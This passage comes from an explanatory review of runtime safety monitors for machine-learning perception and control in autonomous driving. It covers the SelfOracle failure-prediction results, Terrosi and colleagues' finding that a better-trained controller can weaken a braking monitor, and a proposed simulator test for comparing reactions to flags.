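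The sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Four of the five sums would be consistent with 13 dangerous images if some rows were divided by all 2,626 validation images and others by the 87% that showed permitted conditions. In that case, the neural network caught 11 of the 13 and the fuzzy monitor caught none. With so few dangerous images, the test cannot rank the monitors reliably.

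The test also did not simulate driving. In the paper's scenario, the car's tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed images in a row, and a crash follows after five more. The scoring nevertheless counts each missed image as a separate hazard.

### Warnings before a crash

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) examined whether flags come early enough for a reaction. They simulated 72 drives, one for each combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions, such as sunshine, rain, and snow with a changing time of day. The networks convert camera images directly into steering angles, so there is no separate list of objects to correct. The top speed was 30 mph (48 km/h).

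The SelfOracle monitor uses an autoencoder to rebuild each image. It measures how large the errors are in normal driving, then sets a threshold that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed. To avoid reacting to a single odd image, it averages the errors over several images.

SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds in advance. A car braking comfortably at 3 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds to stop from 48 km/h, so the earliest warnings would leave enough time for a gentle stop.

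The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes this line of work as running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. In the 2019 experiment, however, the researchers recorded the drives first and ran the monitor on the images afterwards. They counted a prediction as successful if the alarm came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the crash. They assumed an alarm would start a recovery procedure but did not run one. The 77% is therefore the share of failures with a timely warning, and a real reaction might prevent fewer.

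With the threshold set for 5% false alarms in normal driving, one version of SelfOracle raised an alarm before 149 of the 196 failures of one driving network. It also raised 304 alarms in unfamiliar conditions that were not followed by a failure. With the threshold set for 1%, it predicted 107 failures and raised 183 unnecessary alarms. About two thirds of the alarms in unfamiliar conditions were unnecessary at either setting, so a car that stopped at every alarm would often have stopped when it didn't need to.

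*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later compared SelfOracle with predictors based on the driving network's own uncertainty. Like the earlier work, it compared ways of predicting failures, and it used the same experimental setting.

### When a better controller weakens the monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) carried out the reaction in a simulated car. A neural network controls the car, and a separate safety monitor without ML compares two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car is approaching an obstacle. The monitor brakes if the obstacle is too close.

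They saved the controller at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. They first recorded each drive without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed it and allowed the monitor to brake during the last 2 seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, so

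crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage).

The table shows the results in the lightest traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate fell by 42% without the monitor but rose slightly with it. To prevent that rise, the monitor would have needed a coverage of at least 59% at stage 5. The effect was larger with twice as many vehicles on the road, where the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

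Further training had taught the controller to avoid many crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, so a larger share of the remaining crashes was too difficult for the monitor to prevent. If engineers had measured the coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5, they would have underestimated the car's crash rate by an average of 39% across the four traffic levels.

Terrosi and colleagues present this only as proof that the effect can occur. Their controllers were far worse than those of real cars, and they followed only one sequence of training. The monitor still reduced the number of crashes at every stage, but the experiment was designed so that it could not cause any, since alarms before the last 2 seconds had no effect on the drive and no other car could hit the braking car from behind. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps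 a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, and a car that braked each time would have been almost unusable.

A similar effect could occur when engineers retrain a perception model. If the new detector handles light fog by itself, its remaining errors may come mostly from dense fog, which image restoration cannot repair. The same restoration software would then be less useful. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to reassess the ML component and the monitor together whenever the ML component changes.

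### Comparing reactions on the same flags

None of these experiments applies both a perception-level and a control-level reaction to the same flags in the same scenarios. The layered designs include both kinds, but their tests do not compare the two.

A simulator could make a fair comparison by saving the complete state of the scene when the first flag appears. It would then continue from that moment several times, each time with a different reaction:

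- no reaction
- gentle deceleration
- a hard stop
- a correction of the perception output
- a correction with a time limit, followed by braking if it fails

One more continuation, run with the correct list of objects, would give the perfect-perception baseline for the Residual Hazard. Only the first flag would be the same in every continuation, because a car that brakes receives different images from one that drives on. The monitor would therefore have to keep running in each.

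The simulated traffic needs drivers behind the car who have realistic reaction times, or a hard stop will look safer than it is. The brakes need a realistic delay, and the car must be able to drive on after a false alarm. The safety score should reflect the speed of an impact, so that slowing down before a collision improves the score.

The test scenarios should include missed pedestrians, detections of objects that aren't there, misclassified objects, and false alarms on correct outputs. Researchers should report results for each group separately, because the best reaction probably differs between them. They could estimate the overall effect by weighting each group by how often it occurs in real driving. They should also test several monitor thresholds, because braking is more worthwhile when the monitor raises fewer false alarms.

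Such a test needs far more than 53 simulations. Suppose one reaction leads to a crash after 10% of flags and another after 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 separate flags for each reaction. Running both reactions from the same saved moments reduces this to about 1,200 moments if the two lead to different outcomes in only 6% of cases.

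The test would measure how much harm braking avoids, how often a correction succeeds and the consequences of an unnecessary stop. These results would replace the invented numbers in the earlier comparison of braking and correction. But simulated images differ from real ones, so a dehazer trained on simulated fog could perform better in this test than on a road. Researchers would therefore also need to test the corrections on real recordings and the braking on a test track.
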